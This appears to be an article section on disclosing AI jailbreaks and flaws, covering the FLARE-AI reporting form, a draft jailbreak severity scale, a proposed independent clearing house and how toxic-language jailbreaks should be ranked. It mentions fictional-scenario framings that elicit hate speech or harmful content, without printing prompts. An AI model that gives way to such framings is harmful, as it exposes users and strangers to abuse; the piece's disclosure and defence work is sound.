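FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system released on July 1, 2026, would save researchers from writing a separate report for every company. Longpre and colleagues designed it after comparing 12 existing systems and consulting 49 experts. The number of pieces of information requested by the existing systems ranged from 7 to 53, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Longpre's team found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when their rivals' models could have the same flaw.

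The researcher first states on the form whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. Otherwise, the researcher fills in up to 30 fields, six of them required. The system then produces a file that other programs can read, and the researcher chooses which developers, incident databases and coordinators should receive it. CERT/CC can coordinate repairs among the affected companies, much as it does for software.

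Researchers can use FLARE-AI's form to report attacks that elicit toxic language, because it accepts any flaw that lets someone violate a safety policy, written or unwritten. FLARE-AI doesn't oblige developers to treat a report as important, and at its launch it could deliver reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

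### Would toxic language get priority?

Shared severity scales would make it harder for developers to grade their own failures leniently, but the most detailed recent proposal, Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, would probably give toxic text the lowest grade. The scale covers only hacking and runs from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for how much a jailbreak improves on an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can discover it. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is graded "Informational" regardless of the other scores.

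Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbreak that helped someone find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By this reasoning, a framing that elicits a racist tirade also scores zero, because uncensored models will write one on request.

Developers would need different criteria for ranking flaws that produce toxic language, based more on who reads the text than on what the attacker gains. An attack that makes a public bot abuse strangers should rank well above one that shows the same words to a willing user, even if the prompt is identical.

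Barton-Cooper and Gleave's larger proposal is an independent clearing house that would accept jailbreaks all year, grade them by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help researchers publish their findings and would pay them from a developer-funded pool. It would also publish statistics on the number and severity of jailbreaks it received and how long each developer took to fix them.

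Developers would have to agree to take part, and one that disliked its grades could withdraw its funding. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share information about such flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to disclose how much its members use this agreement.

None of these proposals prioritizes toxic language. FLARE-AI accepts reports of it on the same terms as reports of any other flaw, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mainly discuss weapons and hacking. In its 2025 advisory, CERT/CC called the fictional-scenario jailbreak low in severity on its own, but was concerned that it could be used to elicit harmful content, listing drugs, weapons, phishing and malware but not hate speech.

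That order is right for most reports, especially when the only reader is the person who typed the prompt. A clearing house could make an exception for text that reaches people who didn't ask for it, so that a framing that makes a children's reading app direct toxic language at its users doesn't wait behind a minor hacking jailbreak. It could also break down its repair times by type of harm to show whether developers fix the flaws that produce hate speech.
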